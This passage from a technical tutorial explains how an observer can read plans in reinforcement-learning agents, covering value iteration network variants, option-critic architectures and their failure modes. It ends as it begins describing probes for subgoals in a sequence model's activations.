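The level below a coarse map can be a controller instead of another map. In a continuous-control task, Tamar and colleagues trained a network to push a particle towards a goal with horizontal and vertical forces. The particle had mass and inertia, and the obstacles pushed back when it touched them. The planning module worked on a 16×16 image of the scene. The network cut out the 5×5 patch of values around the particle and passed it to a three-layer controller, which produced the two forces.

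Both networks were trained on 200 layouts and tested on 40 new ones. On the new layouts, the average final distance from the goal was 0.35 for the VIN and 0.59 for a reactive convolutional network. On the training layouts, the distances were 0.30 and 0.39, so most of the reactive network's disadvantage appeared only on new layouts.

The value map in this agent shows roughly where the particle should go, but the right force also depends on the particle's velocity. A particle approaching a corner too fast may have to brake by pushing away from the higher values. An observer should therefore compare the map with the particle's path over many steps rather than with the force at a single step.

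The Wikipedia network from the previous section planned on an even smaller model of its world, the top two levels of categories, which made up less than 3% of the site's more than 6,000 pages. It rewarded each category page according to how similar the page was to the query. These latent states have names, so an observer could list the highest-valued categories and read a rough plan in words. But no single category marks the agent's position in that plan, because the network scores a page by adding up the values of all the categories, weighted by how similar each is to that page.

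Tamar and colleagues trained the network only on routes that began at the root page, yet the planner helped more when the agent started from random pages. They suggest that an agent in the wrong branch of the site has to go back up and choose another, and that a planner can represent this strategy better. This explanation is plausible, but even with the planner the network failed on more than 90% of the queries that started from random pages. In a preliminary experiment on the full Wikipedia, with 4.8 million pages, the planner reduced the error of the network's first choice of link from 52.0% to 50.6%. But the correct link was missing from the network's top four choices in 26.1% of cases with the planner, compared with 24.4% without it.

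### Maps that become coarser with distance

Shrinking the whole map discards detail close to the agent, where the agent needs it most. Schleich, Klamt and Behnke (2019), in *Value Iteration Networks on Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, instead use several maps centred on the robot. For a 32×32 input, there are three maps of 8×8 cells each. The first covers the robot's surroundings at full resolution, the second covers four times the area at half resolution, and the third covers the whole input at a quarter of full resolution. During the sweeps, values from each coarser map fill in the border of the finer one inside it.

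To make up for the lost detail, each cell has two learned features on the second map and six on the third. These could encode, for example, that the robot can enter a block from one side but not from another. Schleich and colleagues compared this design, the AVIN, with an ordinary VIN and a hierarchical VIN. The table gives the share of routes that reached the goal without a collision and in at most twice the optimal number of moves.

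| Test maps | VIN | Hierarchical VIN | AVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles, 32×32 | 91.7% | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Random obstacles, 128×128 | 31.6% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| Mazes, 32×32 | 82.1% | 48.5% | 71.5% |
| Mazes, 64×64 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 59.4% |

Among scattered obstacles, a rough idea of what lies ahead is usually enough. On the largest of these maps, both coarse planners did far better than the VIN, and the AVIN used about a seventh of the VIN's graphics memory. In a maze, nearly every cell matters, and merging four of them can erase the only passage. The hierarchical VIN's 14.2% may overstate the problem for the original design, because Schleich and colleagues' version had three levels and made only two sweeps on each of the finer ones.

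The AVIN's better results in mazes suggest that its extra features contain useful information about passages. These features have no labels, and an observer who plots one shade per coarse cell will miss whatever they encode. On the mazes, the plain VIN was the most successful of the three and the easiest to read.

Schleich and colleagues also used the AVIN to drive a simulated four-legged rescue robot with wheels on its feet. The planner added a layer for each direction the robot could face and accounted for where the wheels would touch the ground. It found routes to seven of nine goals, including some that required the robot to pass over obstacles between its legs. The other two required turning in a narrow space, and the planned paths for them ended by alternating between two neighbouring poses.

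Unlike these upper levels, the planner in a method called VI-RL issues instructions that an observer could record. It runs value iteration on a rough representation of the environment, such as a floor plan, and passes subgoals from the resulting plan to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The planner's transition model is learned from the robot's own attempts, so it can account for moves that look short on the floor plan but that the robot often fails to make.

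In simulated navigation, VI-RL clearly outperformed reinforcement learning without a hierarchy. It matched ordinary hierarchical reinforcement learning on single layouts and could also handle multiple layouts. Its advantage over other trainable planners appeared mainly in a parking task with difficult vehicle dynamics. Someone who logs the subgoals can see which one the planner set at each point and where the robot went. They can also test the planner's transition model by comparing the predicted chance of reaching each subgoal with how often the controller reached it.

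### More sweeps on one map

*Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows why raising $K$ does not help an ordinary VIN plan further in practice, though it could in principle. On 25×25 mazes, a VIN with 30 sweeps solved 98.8% of tasks whose shortest path had at most 60 steps, while one with 150 sweeps solved 0.2% of the same tasks.

Value iteration itself does not get worse with more sweeps, but training has to pass an error signal back through all of them. In a very deep network, this signal can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control (vanishing and exploding gradients). The maximum over actions adds to the problem because only the winning channel in each cell passes the signal back. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of winning channels using entropy, which is zero when the same channel always wins, and found that it fell from 0.63 with 60 sweeps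 to 0.00 with 300. An observer could see this collapse by colouring each cell by its winning channel.

Their Highway VIN groups the sweeps into blocks of $N_b$. The first sweep in a block is an ordinary one. During training, the rest follow randomly chosen actions instead of the best ones, which spreads the error signal over more channels and cells. A "filter gate" keeps an explored value only where it is higher than the value from the ordinary sweep. An "aggregate gate" then averages the results from all the layers in the block, so the error signal can skip layers on its way back:

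$$\bar V^{(n+N_b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{N_b} A_k \max\bigl\{\bar{\mathcal V}^{(n+k)},\ \bar V^{(n+1)}\bigr\}$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal V}^{(n+k)}$ is the value after $k$ sweeps of the block, and the weights $A_k$ are positive and sum to 1. After training, every sweep takes the best action.

With 300 layers, the Highway VIN solved 90.1% of the 25×25 tasks that required 130 to 230 steps, while the best ordinary VIN solved 7.9%. A network with the skip connections but without the exploration or the filter gate solved 17.5%, so easier training alone was not enough.

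The Highway VIN still has a reward map and a value map. On the maze that Wang and colleagues plotted, cells far from the goal had higher values than in the VIN, so an observer should find it easier to trace the distant parts of a route. But each block's output mixes earlier sweeps with later ones, so that output no longer gives the values after a definite number of steps.

A second group with the same lead author went much deeper. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, argue that depth was only part of the problem. The VIN also plans with the same kernel in every cell, however different the surroundings. Their Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN) uses a small convolutional network to produce a separate kernel $\bar T_{i,j,\bar a}$ for each cell and action from the nearby part of the map:

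$$\bar V^{(n)}(i,j) = \max_{\bar a} \sum_{u,v} \bar T_{i,j,\bar a}(u,v)\,\bigl[\bar R(i+u,j+v) + \bar V^{(n-1)}(i+u,j+v)\bigr]$$

A softmax makes the weights in each kernel positive and makes them sum to 1. Without it, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task.

To train so many layers, Wang and colleagues also penalised wrong moves at intermediate layers. If the shortest path in a training example has $l$ steps, the training algorithm applies the penalty at every tenth layer from layer $l$ onwards, as well as at the last layer. Applying it at every layer, including those too shallow for information about the goal to have reached them, gave worse results than leaving out the intermediate penalties.

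The next table shows success rates from their maze experiments. For each method, they chose the depth that worked best.

| Maze and shortest path | VIN | Gated Path Planning Network | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, 1–100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| 35×35, 200–300 steps | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100×100, 1–600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 100.0% |
| 100×100, 600–1,200 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
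| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

On the 100×100 mazes, DT-VIN had 5,000 layers and the other networks did best with 600. With 3×3 kernels, 600 sweeps cannot carry information further than 600 steps, so some of the zeros follow from the depth. Wang and colleagues also tried the VIN and the Highway VIN with 5,000 layers and the results were no better, so the comparison is still informative for those two. The Gated Path Planning Network needed too much memory for that test.

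DT-VIN should be easier to read than the original VIN in one respect, because each kernel has the form of a set of transition probabilities. For any cell beside a wall, an observer can see the probability the kernel gives to each action moving the agent into the wall. The experiments did not measure whether these probabilities matched the real walls.

However, the values have a different scale because the update has no discount factor. Suppose the goal cell has a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the latent agent can stay at the goal. After $N$ sweeps, a cell $L$ steps away has a value of about $N-L+1$, so values fall by the same amount with each step away from the goal instead of by the same proportion. This keeps distant cells distinguishable on a plot.

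The extra penalties during training may also help an observer, because they train the final layer to give correct moves from the values at intermediate layers, provided the goal is close enough. An observer could apply the final layer after every tenth sweep to see how the route develops. In an ordinary VIN, the final layer is trained only on values from the last sweep, so its output from earlier sweeps may mean little.

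These mazes are large but otherwise easy for a planner. The networks learned from shortest paths, and training DT-VIN requires the length of each path. A robot learning by trial and error would have to estimate that length.

### Planning without a grid

Many tasks have no map on which to draw values. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) designed a planner for such tasks, the XLVIN. They also object to reducing each state to one reward and one value, because any error in those numbers passes directly into the plan. They call this problem an algorithmic bottleneck.

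The XLVIN first converts the observation of state $s$ into a vector $z(s)$. A transition model $T$ then predicts how each action $a$ would change the vector:

$$z(s) + T(z(s),a) \approx z(s')$$

The network applies every action to the current state, then every action to each result, and so on for $K$ steps. A graph neural network called the executor passes information back through the resulting tree to the current state. Deac and colleagues trained the executor beforehand to imitate value iteration on small random MDPs, then froze it and removed the component that turned its vectors back into values. The final policy receives the current state's vector from before and after the executor updates it.

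This worked well when data were scarce. After ten episodes of a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, the XLVIN scored 199.2, compared with 104.6 for the same agent without a planner and 117.1 for a similar planner that used single numbers.

Removing the bottleneck also removes the reward and value maps that an observer would read. The observer still knows which actions lead to each point in the tree, because the network generated the points in a fixed order. In the corridor, a four-step tree with two possible moves per step contains 16 sequences. One of them goes left twice and comes back to cell 3 with the key, but reaching the goal would take eight steps and 256 sequences. The tree also doesn't directly show which sequence the network favors.

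Deac and colleagues tested whether the vectors contained values by training an XLVIN on 8×8 mazes, computing the true values exactly, and fitting a linear regression from the vectors to those values. The regression explained about 85% of the variation in the true values before the executor ran and almost all of it afterwards.

An observer can recover the values with a probe, but fitting the probe required the true values, which nobody has for most tasks that lack a map. The regression also does not establish that the policy uses the values. The 85% suggests that the first part of the network had already computed much of the value information from the image of the maze, which shows the goal. This may be why four steps of planning were enough for goals more than four steps away, and it means that an observer who studied only the tree would miss part of the plan.

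### Planners from 2025 and 2026

More recent systems for realistic navigation continue to move away from separate, readable planning maps. *P3Nav* (2026) describes an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language. Its modules detect landmarks and predict the future states of the agent and the scene. The system is deliberately designed to pass the modules' internal features to the planner instead of converting their output into symbols a person could read. This loses less information and lets the whole system be trained together. The paper reports the best results to date on three instruction-following benchmarks.

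*NavWAM* (2026) trains one model to predict future camera images, progress towards the goal and the robot's next actions. It outperformed planners that search over actions with a world model and was competitive with a larger network that outputs actions directly, though its real-robot test had only 24 runs in four environments. The predicted images and progress values may be easier for a person to understand than a grid of latent rewards. By default, however, the system does not choose actions by comparing these values, so an observer would have to intervene on the predictions to find out how much the actions depend on them.

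When the agent cannot observe the full state, standard value iteration methods store the value function as a set of vectors with one number for every state, which becomes impractical when there are very many states. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vectors with a set of neural networks and reports near-optimal solutions to problems too large for existing offline planners. An observer can still compute the value of any situation, but there is no complete table of values to inspect.

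These systems solve different tasks from the 2024 mazes, so their results do not show whether any of them plans further ahead than DT-VIN.

### Signs that a plan is too short or too coarse

Flat values around the agent are the clearest warning that the plan does not reach the goal, but values can also look flat because of how they are plotted. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a goal worth 1, neighbouring cells about 50 steps away have values of roughly 0.0057 and 0.0052. These look identical on an ordinary colour scale, although the cell with the higher value is still the one closer to the goal. Plotting the rank of each value instead will show the difference.

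A more reliable test is to move the goal to another distant cell and run the network again. If the $\bar Q$ values at the agent's position stay exactly the same, the agent's choice cannot depend on where the goal is. In a VIN with shared kernels, the observer can also run extra sweeps and see whether the arrows near the agent change direction. A change is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that the original plan was too short, because extra sweeps may produce larger values than those the final layer was trained on.

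A plan that is too coarse may run through a wall. If a coarse map of the corridor merged cell 4 with the door in cell 5, the block would be half open and half closed. A network that treated the block as open would plan a coarse route right from cell 3 without the key. To catch this, an observer can lay the coarse route over the full map and search for a passage between each pair of neighbouring blocks. The fine level may find a way round, so a missing passage matters only if the fine plan follows the coarse one into the wall.

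A planned route that keeps changing is another sign. If the whole map is visible and nothing on it moves, a complete plan should stay much the same as the agent carries it out, apart from switches between equally good routes. On a 128×128 map that Schleich and colleagues plotted, the hierarchical VIN responded to obstacles only as it came close to them. An observer who saved the decoded route at every step would see such a plan change repeatedly, even though the agent had received no new information.

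The simulated rescue robot got stuck alternating between two poses, which would show up as two arrows pointing at each other. With an ordinary VIN, an observer can look for such pairs on a single plot before the agent moves. The AVIN centres its maps on the robot, so the observer has to run it once from each pose and compare the two moves.

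## Reading the plan in an options-based policy

A coarse map merges places, whereas an option merges moves. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three components:

- The initiation set $I_o$ contains the states in which the agent may start option $o$.
- The policy $\pi_o(a|s)$ gives the probability of each move while the option is running.
- The termination function $\beta_o(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$.

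One example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where there is a door. Following the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open.

The corridor needs two options:

| Option | May start in | Policy | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | cells 2 to 4, without the key | move left | on entering cell 1 |
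| Go to the goal | cells 1 to 6, with the key | move right | on entering cell 7 |

Under call-and-return execution, the agent uses a policy over options to choose one of the options that can start in the current state. It follows that option's policy until the option ends, then uses the policy over options to choose again. In the corridor, the agent chooses an option twice and moves eight times. A single move also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so the agent can use the same policy to choose between single moves and longer options.

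An observer has to record which option is running as well as the states and moves, because the move in a given state can depend on the option. Suppose the corridor agent had a third option for carrying the key back to cell 1. In cell 3 with the key, it would go left under that option and right under "go to the goal". Some options also depend on how long they have been running, such as one that times out after 20 moves. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than its original plan by interrupting an option when switching has become more valuable. In such an agent, an option can end in a state where $\beta_o(s)$ is 0, so the observer also needs to know whether the agent interrupts options.

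### Planning with option models

An option model predicts what will happen if the agent starts an option in a given state. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write its two parts as

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{K}\gamma^{t-1}R_t \,\middle|\, S_0=s\right], \qquad p(s'|s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\Pr\{K=k,\ S_k=s' \mid S_0=s\}$$

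Here $K$ is the number of moves the option lasts. The first part is the discounted reward the option will collect. The second is the chance that it will end in $s'$, reduced by a factor of $\gamma$ for every move it takes to get there. The value of choosing the option is then

$$Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,o)\,V(s')$$

Value iteration sets $V(s)$ to the highest $Q(s,o)$ among the options that may start in $s$. The formula has no separate discount factor because $p$ already contains it. If every option lasts one move, this is ordinary value iteration.

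The two models that matter for the corridor are:

| Option and starting cell | Reward collected | Final state | $p$ of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key, from cell 3 | 0 | cell 1 with the key | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ |
| Go to the goal, from cell 1 | $0.9^5 = 0.59$ | cell 7 | $0.9^6 = 0.53$ |

With all values starting at zero, the first update gives cell 1 with the key a value of 0.59. The second gives cell 3 without the key a value of $0 + 0.81 \times 0.59 = 0.478$. A planner that considers single moves needs eight sweeps to reach the same value.

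The models still contain the eight moves, and the agent has to learn those models before it can plan with them. Learning them is worth the effort if the agent uses them for many plans. Klissarov and colleagues note in their overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning that planning with options also takes fewer predictions to cover the same distance, so prediction errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

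### How the option-critic learns its options

A designer can write the corridor's options by hand, but for most tasks the agent has to learn them. Earlier methods usually picked out subgoals first and then trained a policy to reach each one. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how an agent could learn its options from the task's reward alone, once a designer had set the number of options.

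The agent jointly learns a policy over options, a policy and a termination function for each option, and a critic that estimates values. It does not learn initiation sets, and every option may start in every state.

The critic's estimates depend on one another. The value of making move $a$ while option $o$ is running is

$$Q_U(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,U(o,s')$$

where $U(o,s')$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with that option running. On arrival the option either continues or ends:

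$$U(o,s') = \bigl(1-\beta_o(s')\bigr)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

$V(s')$ is the average value of the options that the policy over options might choose there.

Bacon and colleagues prove two theorems about how a small change to the agent's parameters would change its expected return. The first concerns the parameters $\theta$ of the options' policies. With $d(s,o)$ as the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state $s$ with option $o$ running, the gradient is

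$$\sum_{s,o} d(s,o)\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a|s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q_U(s,o,a)$$

Following this gradient makes actions with a high $Q_U$ more likely. $Q_U$ counts reward from the whole task, including reward collected after the option ends, so training never assigns an option its own subgoal. Any subgoal an observer finds in an option is a by-product of training.

The second theorem concerns the parameters $\vartheta$ of the termination functions. With $d'$ as a similar weighting, shifted by one step, the gradient is

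$$-\sum_{s',o} d'(s',o)\,\frac{\partial\beta_o(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

The advantage $A$ is the value of continuing with the option minus the value of choosing afresh. Suppose the agent is in cell 1 with the key, and "fetch the key" would push left against the end of the corridor for one more move before ending. Continuing is worth $0.9 \times 0.59 = 0.53$ and choosing afresh is worth 0.59, so the advantage is −0.06. Training then raises the probability that the option ends there.

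In the first experiment, the agent had to cross a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, and each move failed with a probability of one third. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers moved the goal. On average over 350 runs, the option-critic recovered faster than two agents without options. When the agent had four or eight options, they were most likely to end near the doorways, although the researchers had not programmed the agent to treat doorways as useful.

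The researchers also trained agents with eight options on four Atari games. In three of them, the option-critic scored higher than DQN, the standard deep reinforcement learning agent of the time, which had no options. When they allowed only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialised in button sequences that included up and the other in sequences that included down. These 2016 results showed that an agent could learn options and a policy over them together. The evidence that people could understand the options was weaker and consisted mainly of plots and examples such as Seaquest.

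### From a log to a name

An observer can read the options of a trained agent in four steps:

1. Log the state, the running option's identifier and the move at every step, and record each time an option ends. An agent can end an option and immediately choose it again, so count endings separately from switches.
2. Map where each option starts, where it runs and where it ends. The termination function also gives a probability for states the agent never visited, but mark those states separately because training may not have shaped them.
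3. Name the option from its effects, by comparing the state in which it starts with the state in which it ends.
4. Test the name by starting the option in new states and changing whatever the name refers to.

In the corridor, the log shows option 1 for two moves and option 2 for six. The map shows that option 1 always ends in cell 1 with the key. This fits "fetch the key", "go to cell 1" and "go left until the agent has the key". If the observer moves the key to cell 2, an option that goes to cell 1 will continue to cell 1 after picking it up, while the other two will stop in cell 2. If the key is in cell 4, only an option that fetches the key will turn right from cell 3.

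The third step uses effects because a description of the moves can leave out their purpose. "Up" and "down" are accurate names for the two Seaquest options, but they do not explain why the submarine rises. An observer could test whether the "up" option responds to low oxygen by starting it from similar positions, first with the oxygen bar full and then with it nearly empty.

The option identifier affects behaviour only if the options behave differently. An observer can test this by overriding the policy over options, running each option from the same state, and comparing the results. If two options make the same moves and end in the same places, they are the same skill under different identifiers, and a switch between them does not indicate a change of plan.

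### The current option and the ones after it

A log shows what the agent is doing now. At the start of the corridor, the log has one entry, "fetch the key". The policy over options adds no entries for later steps, because it only chooses an option for the current state. The value of 0.478 depends on the reward at the goal, but nobody could recover "go to the goal" from that number.

To find the next step, the observer needs an option model, which predicts that "fetch the key" will end with the agent in cell 1, holding the key. In that predicted state, the policy over options selects "go to the goal", and the model of that option predicts the end of the episode. The observer now has the whole two-step plan before the agent has moved.

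Whether the agent had this plan depends on how it chooses its options. If it plans with option models, the look-ahead repeats comparisons that its planner made, although the planner may have stored only the resulting values. Bacon and colleagues' agents instead learned option values from experience, without option models. For such an agent, the observer has to fit the models, so the list is only the observer's prediction, like the route joined from two value maps of the corridor.

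The models that suit a planner can mislead someone reading the plan because their weights combine probability with delay. The weight of 0.81 for "fetch the key" could describe an option that always reaches the key in two moves, or one that takes one move but succeeds only 90% of the time. An observer who wants to know how likely each step is to succeed needs a second model, fitted without discounting.

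Sutton and colleagues' planner uses a model that predicts the average features of the final state. They point out that this loses no information needed for planning if the values are a linear function of the features, but the average can still hide from a reader where the option ends. If an option ends in cell 1 half the time and in cell 5 half the time, and one feature is the cell number, the average without discounting is cell 3, where the option never ends. Applying the policy over options to this average could add a step to the plan that the agent will never take. Sampling individual final states and following each one is better, and produces a branching plan. Even then, good models of single options do not guarantee that a chain of them will succeed.

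### How learned options go wrong

The most basic failure is that options end after one step. Bacon and colleagues found that their options tended to get shorter during training, which they expected because single actions are enough to solve any MDP. The termination gradient contributes to this shortening. If the policy over options always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s)$ equals the largest $Q(s,o)$, so the advantage can never be positive. The gradient then either raises the probability of ending or leaves it unchanged in every state.

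The average option duration in the log falls towards one step. A corridor agent with this problem would produce eight log entries for its eight moves, so an observer would learn no more from the options than from the moves.

The opposite failure is that one option takes over. Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, report that an option-critic agent with four options in the four rooms used one option 88.12% of the time, another 11.88%, and the remaining two never. The log of such an agent is easy to follow but gives little information, because the agent makes almost all of its decisions inside one option's policy. An observer should count usage separately for each training run. Across ten runs, each option's average share was close to a quarter, because different options took over in different runs.

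In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in simulated walking robots with two options. On the standard tasks, the agent used one option to gain momentum at the start of the episode and never used it again. The log would record one early switch, but not how the robot walked for the rest of the episode.

The third failure is harder to see because the log can look normal. An option may do different things in different states, so a name that fits it in one part of the environment may be wrong in another. When Sutton and colleagues examined option-critic agents in a four-room grid, the agents reached the goal reliably, but some of their options looked like random behaviour in most of the grid. The agents had learned only about the states they usually visited. Names given to these options from successful episodes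 would be wrong as soon as the agent started somewhere new.

An option's meaning can also change over time. Chunduru and Precup compared snapshots of an option-critic agent taken 100,000 frames apart and found that its options kept changing even after its performance had settled. A name that passed every test on one snapshot may be wrong for the next, so the observer has to repeat the tests after any further training.

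An observer can detect an option whose meaning depends on the state by colouring each starting state according to where the option ends. If the colours form separate regions, the option's name needs a condition, since the option might go to the doorway from the left room but to the goal from the right room. If the colours are scattered among neighbouring states, the option may have no useful name there.

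### Charging for switches

To keep options from being too short, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient, so that an option nearly as good as the best one would continue. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this margin in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They assume that following an option takes almost no computation, while choosing a new one does take computation, so they apply a penalty $\eta$, the deliberation cost, whenever an option ends. The termination gradient then uses $A + \eta$ in place of $A$.

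If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ after each move, its average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. A one-step option incurs the full $\eta$ every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average penalty for an option that continues 90% of the time is $0.19\,\eta$. Harb and colleagues report better performance and interpretability in Atari games. They argue that longer options are easier to understand because one identifier stands for more behaviour.

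This argument has a limit, because a remedy for options that are too short can push the agent towards one option that controls the whole episode. In the corridor, a single option could go left without the key, go right with it, and run for the whole episode, with a return of 0.478. The plan with two options incurs the deliberation cost when it switches after the second move, so its return is only $0.478 - 0.81\,\eta$. Any positive deliberation cost therefore favours the single option, even though an observer learns nothing about the plan from seeing that option run.

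The right cost also depends on the task. A cost above 0.59 would exceed all the reward the corridor agent could still get after picking up the key, so the agent would do better to stay in "fetch the key" and keep pushing against the end of the corridor than to switch to another option. If the goal were worth 100, the same cost would have little effect.

Klissarov and colleagues had this problem with their simulated robots. Options with a deliberation cost improved results on most tasks, but performance did not rise steadily with the cost, which they attribute to the differing scale of the returns. Their clearest success was a hopping robot with blocks of ice in its path. Only the agent with options learned to get past the ice. It used one option to hop when no ice was near and both options to cross the ice. They conclude that options help most in tasks that divide obviously into parts, and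 an observer should probably expect readable options in those tasks too.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that depends on the state. Their agent learns to predict how much better the running option is than the best alternative:

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ Q(s,o) - \max_{o'\neq o} Q(s,o')\Bigr\}$$

Suppose either corridor option may start anywhere. If we ignore costs, "fetch the key" is worth 0.53 in cell 2 without the key, and "go to the goal" is worth 0 because it leads to a closed door. Ending the first option there to switch to the second would lose 0.53. In cell 1 with the key, "go to the goal" is the better option, so switching to it loses nothing. An observer could plot this loss to see where the agent is committed to its current option and where it is ready to switch.

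In the Pinball task, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, the researchers moved the goal halfway through training. Their agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten episodes with the new goal, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. They ran each method ten times and call their conclusions descriptive. They also leave open whether the learned costs and values always converge together. The experiments tested navigation and adaptation, so it remains unknown whether the options were easier to name. The method controls how long options last but does not directly make them behave differently from one another.

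### Giving options different inputs

Chunduru and Precup address the division of labour instead. In their attention option-critic, each option has a mask $h_o$ of numbers between 0 and 1, which multiplies the observation before the option receives it:

$$x_o = h_o \odot s$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each number in the observation by the corresponding number in the mask. Training rewards the agent for masks that differ from one another. In the four-rooms environment, it also penalises masks that change sharply between neighbouring states on a route, which discourages frequent switching.

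In the four-rooms environment, the observation has one entry for each cell, so each option's mask is a map of where that option applies. In the run that Chunduru and Precup plotted, the agent used its four options 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1% of the time. The options changed little as training continued. When they moved the goal or blocked a doorway, the masks stayed in the same places, so an observer who had already named the options could have kept many of the names. The agent also adapted faster than the option-critic, which largely relearned its options.

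The masks are still only a rough guide. Chunduru and Precup report a 0.17 probability that an option runs where its mask is below 0.01. A mask also shows where an option applies but not what it does there, so the observer still has to map where the option ends.

With eight options instead of four, some training runs did not converge in the time allowed, and the researchers excluded them from that comparison. They suggest that requiring variety spread the options too thin. In Seaquest, where the masks applied to features inside the network, they could say only that one option appeared to focus on fish and divers, and the other on the oxygen bar and objects entering the screen.

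### Subtasks that count the task's reward

Sutton and colleagues' reward-respecting subtasks give each option a purpose before training begins. A designer or an earlier stage of learning picks a feature of the state, such as being in a hallway. The option then learns to collect as much of the task's ordinary reward as it can and to stop where it will receive a high stopping value:

$$z^i(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w^i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

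Here $\hat v(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ on the main task, $x_i(s)$ is the chosen feature, $w_i$ is that feature's weight in the estimate, and $\bar w^i$ is a more optimistic weight. The last term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is present.

In the corridor, the feature could be having the key. Suppose the bonus is $b$ and the estimated values are exact. Stopping in cell 1 with the key is worth $0.59 + b$. Continuing for $k$ moves before stopping is worth $0.59 + 0.9^k b$, because the values rise along the route exactly as fast as discounting reduces them. Any positive bonus therefore makes the option stop as soon as it has the key. Without a bonus, stopping there and continuing to the goal are worth the same, so there is no reason for the option to be a separate skill.

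An experiment in a two-room grid tested whether the ordinary reward matters when training an option. A region with a reward of −1 per step lay between the start and the hallway. An option trained only to reach the hallway as quickly as possible went through this region, while a reward-respecting option went around it. Adding the reward-respecting option to the single moves made planning much faster, but adding the other option made it slower.

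In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable moves, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, then options derived from the grid's layout, and finally option-critic options. A planner that used only single moves ended with slightly higher estimated values than all of them, although Sutton and colleagues caution that this difference may not be meaningful.

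An observer can name an option after its chosen feature and test whether the name fits the option's behaviour, though the name may still need a condition. In the two-room grid, the hallway option went to the hallway from most states, but from states near the goal it went straight to the goal because that was worth more. When the bonus weight was 100 instead of 1, the option took the shortest path to the hallway, even though that path went through the penalties. A larger bonus can therefore make an option's behaviour match its name more closely while making the option worse for the task.

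The method does not discover which features are worth pursuing. Someone who already knows that hallways matter has done part of the discovery, and Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reduces option discovery to choosing features.

### How well discovery works now

The 2025 overview by Klissarov and colleagues concludes that it is still unclear what makes a good set of options, or which problems benefit from having one. Finding options takes computation and sometimes extra experience, which is worthwhile only if the agent uses the options enough. A fixed set of options can also exclude the best behaviour. Their example is a skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. If it failed, the log would still show "open the door" even though the door was shut.

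Researchers now look for options in recorded data and pretrained models as well as in an agent's own experience. For instance, a robot with a language model can plan over skills that already have names. The observer does not have to invent these names but still has to test whether they are accurate.

Ten years after the option-critic, Ammoura and colleagues still treat the collapse into one-step options as a problem to solve. They tested their remedy in four rooms and Pinball, which Bacon and colleagues had also used in 2016, so the results are weak evidence about larger tasks. An observer inspecting a newly trained agent should check how long its options last and how often it uses each one before trying to name any of them.

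## Recovering options from a sequence model's activations

An options-based agent at least outputs an identifier for the skill it is using. A network trained only to predict the next move has no such output, even if the behaviour it predicts is made up of skills. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for skills inside networks of this kind. The Google team's procedure has four stages:

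1. Train a sequence model on recordings of agents whose subgoals are hidden.
2. Train probes to find the subgoals in the model's activations.
3. Insert a controller for each subgoal into the model, and see whether the model then pursues that subgoal.
4. Train a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the controllers and decide when to switch, without any subgoal labels.

### The tasks and the recordings

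The first environment is a 7×7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells in random places. The agent must step on the colours in a set order, and stepping on the wrong one ends the episode. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and visiting both colours of a pair in order is one subgoal. Each training task is a sequence of three pairs. The test task is a sequence of six, and none of its five transitions from one pair to the next occurs in any training task.

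In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to visit colours on a plane divided into 4×4 cells. Each colour is one subgoal. The agent controls the forces at the ant's eight joints, so reaching a single colour takes many actions. The training tasks have three colours and the test task has four, again in an order where every pair of consecutive colours is new.

The recordings contain what expert agents observed and did. They include no rewards or task descriptions, and the observations show where the colours are but not which one the expert is after. The sequence model learns by minimising

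$$-\sum_t \bigl[\ln p(a_t|o_{1:t}) + \lambda \ln p(o_{t+1}|o_{1:t})\bigr]$$

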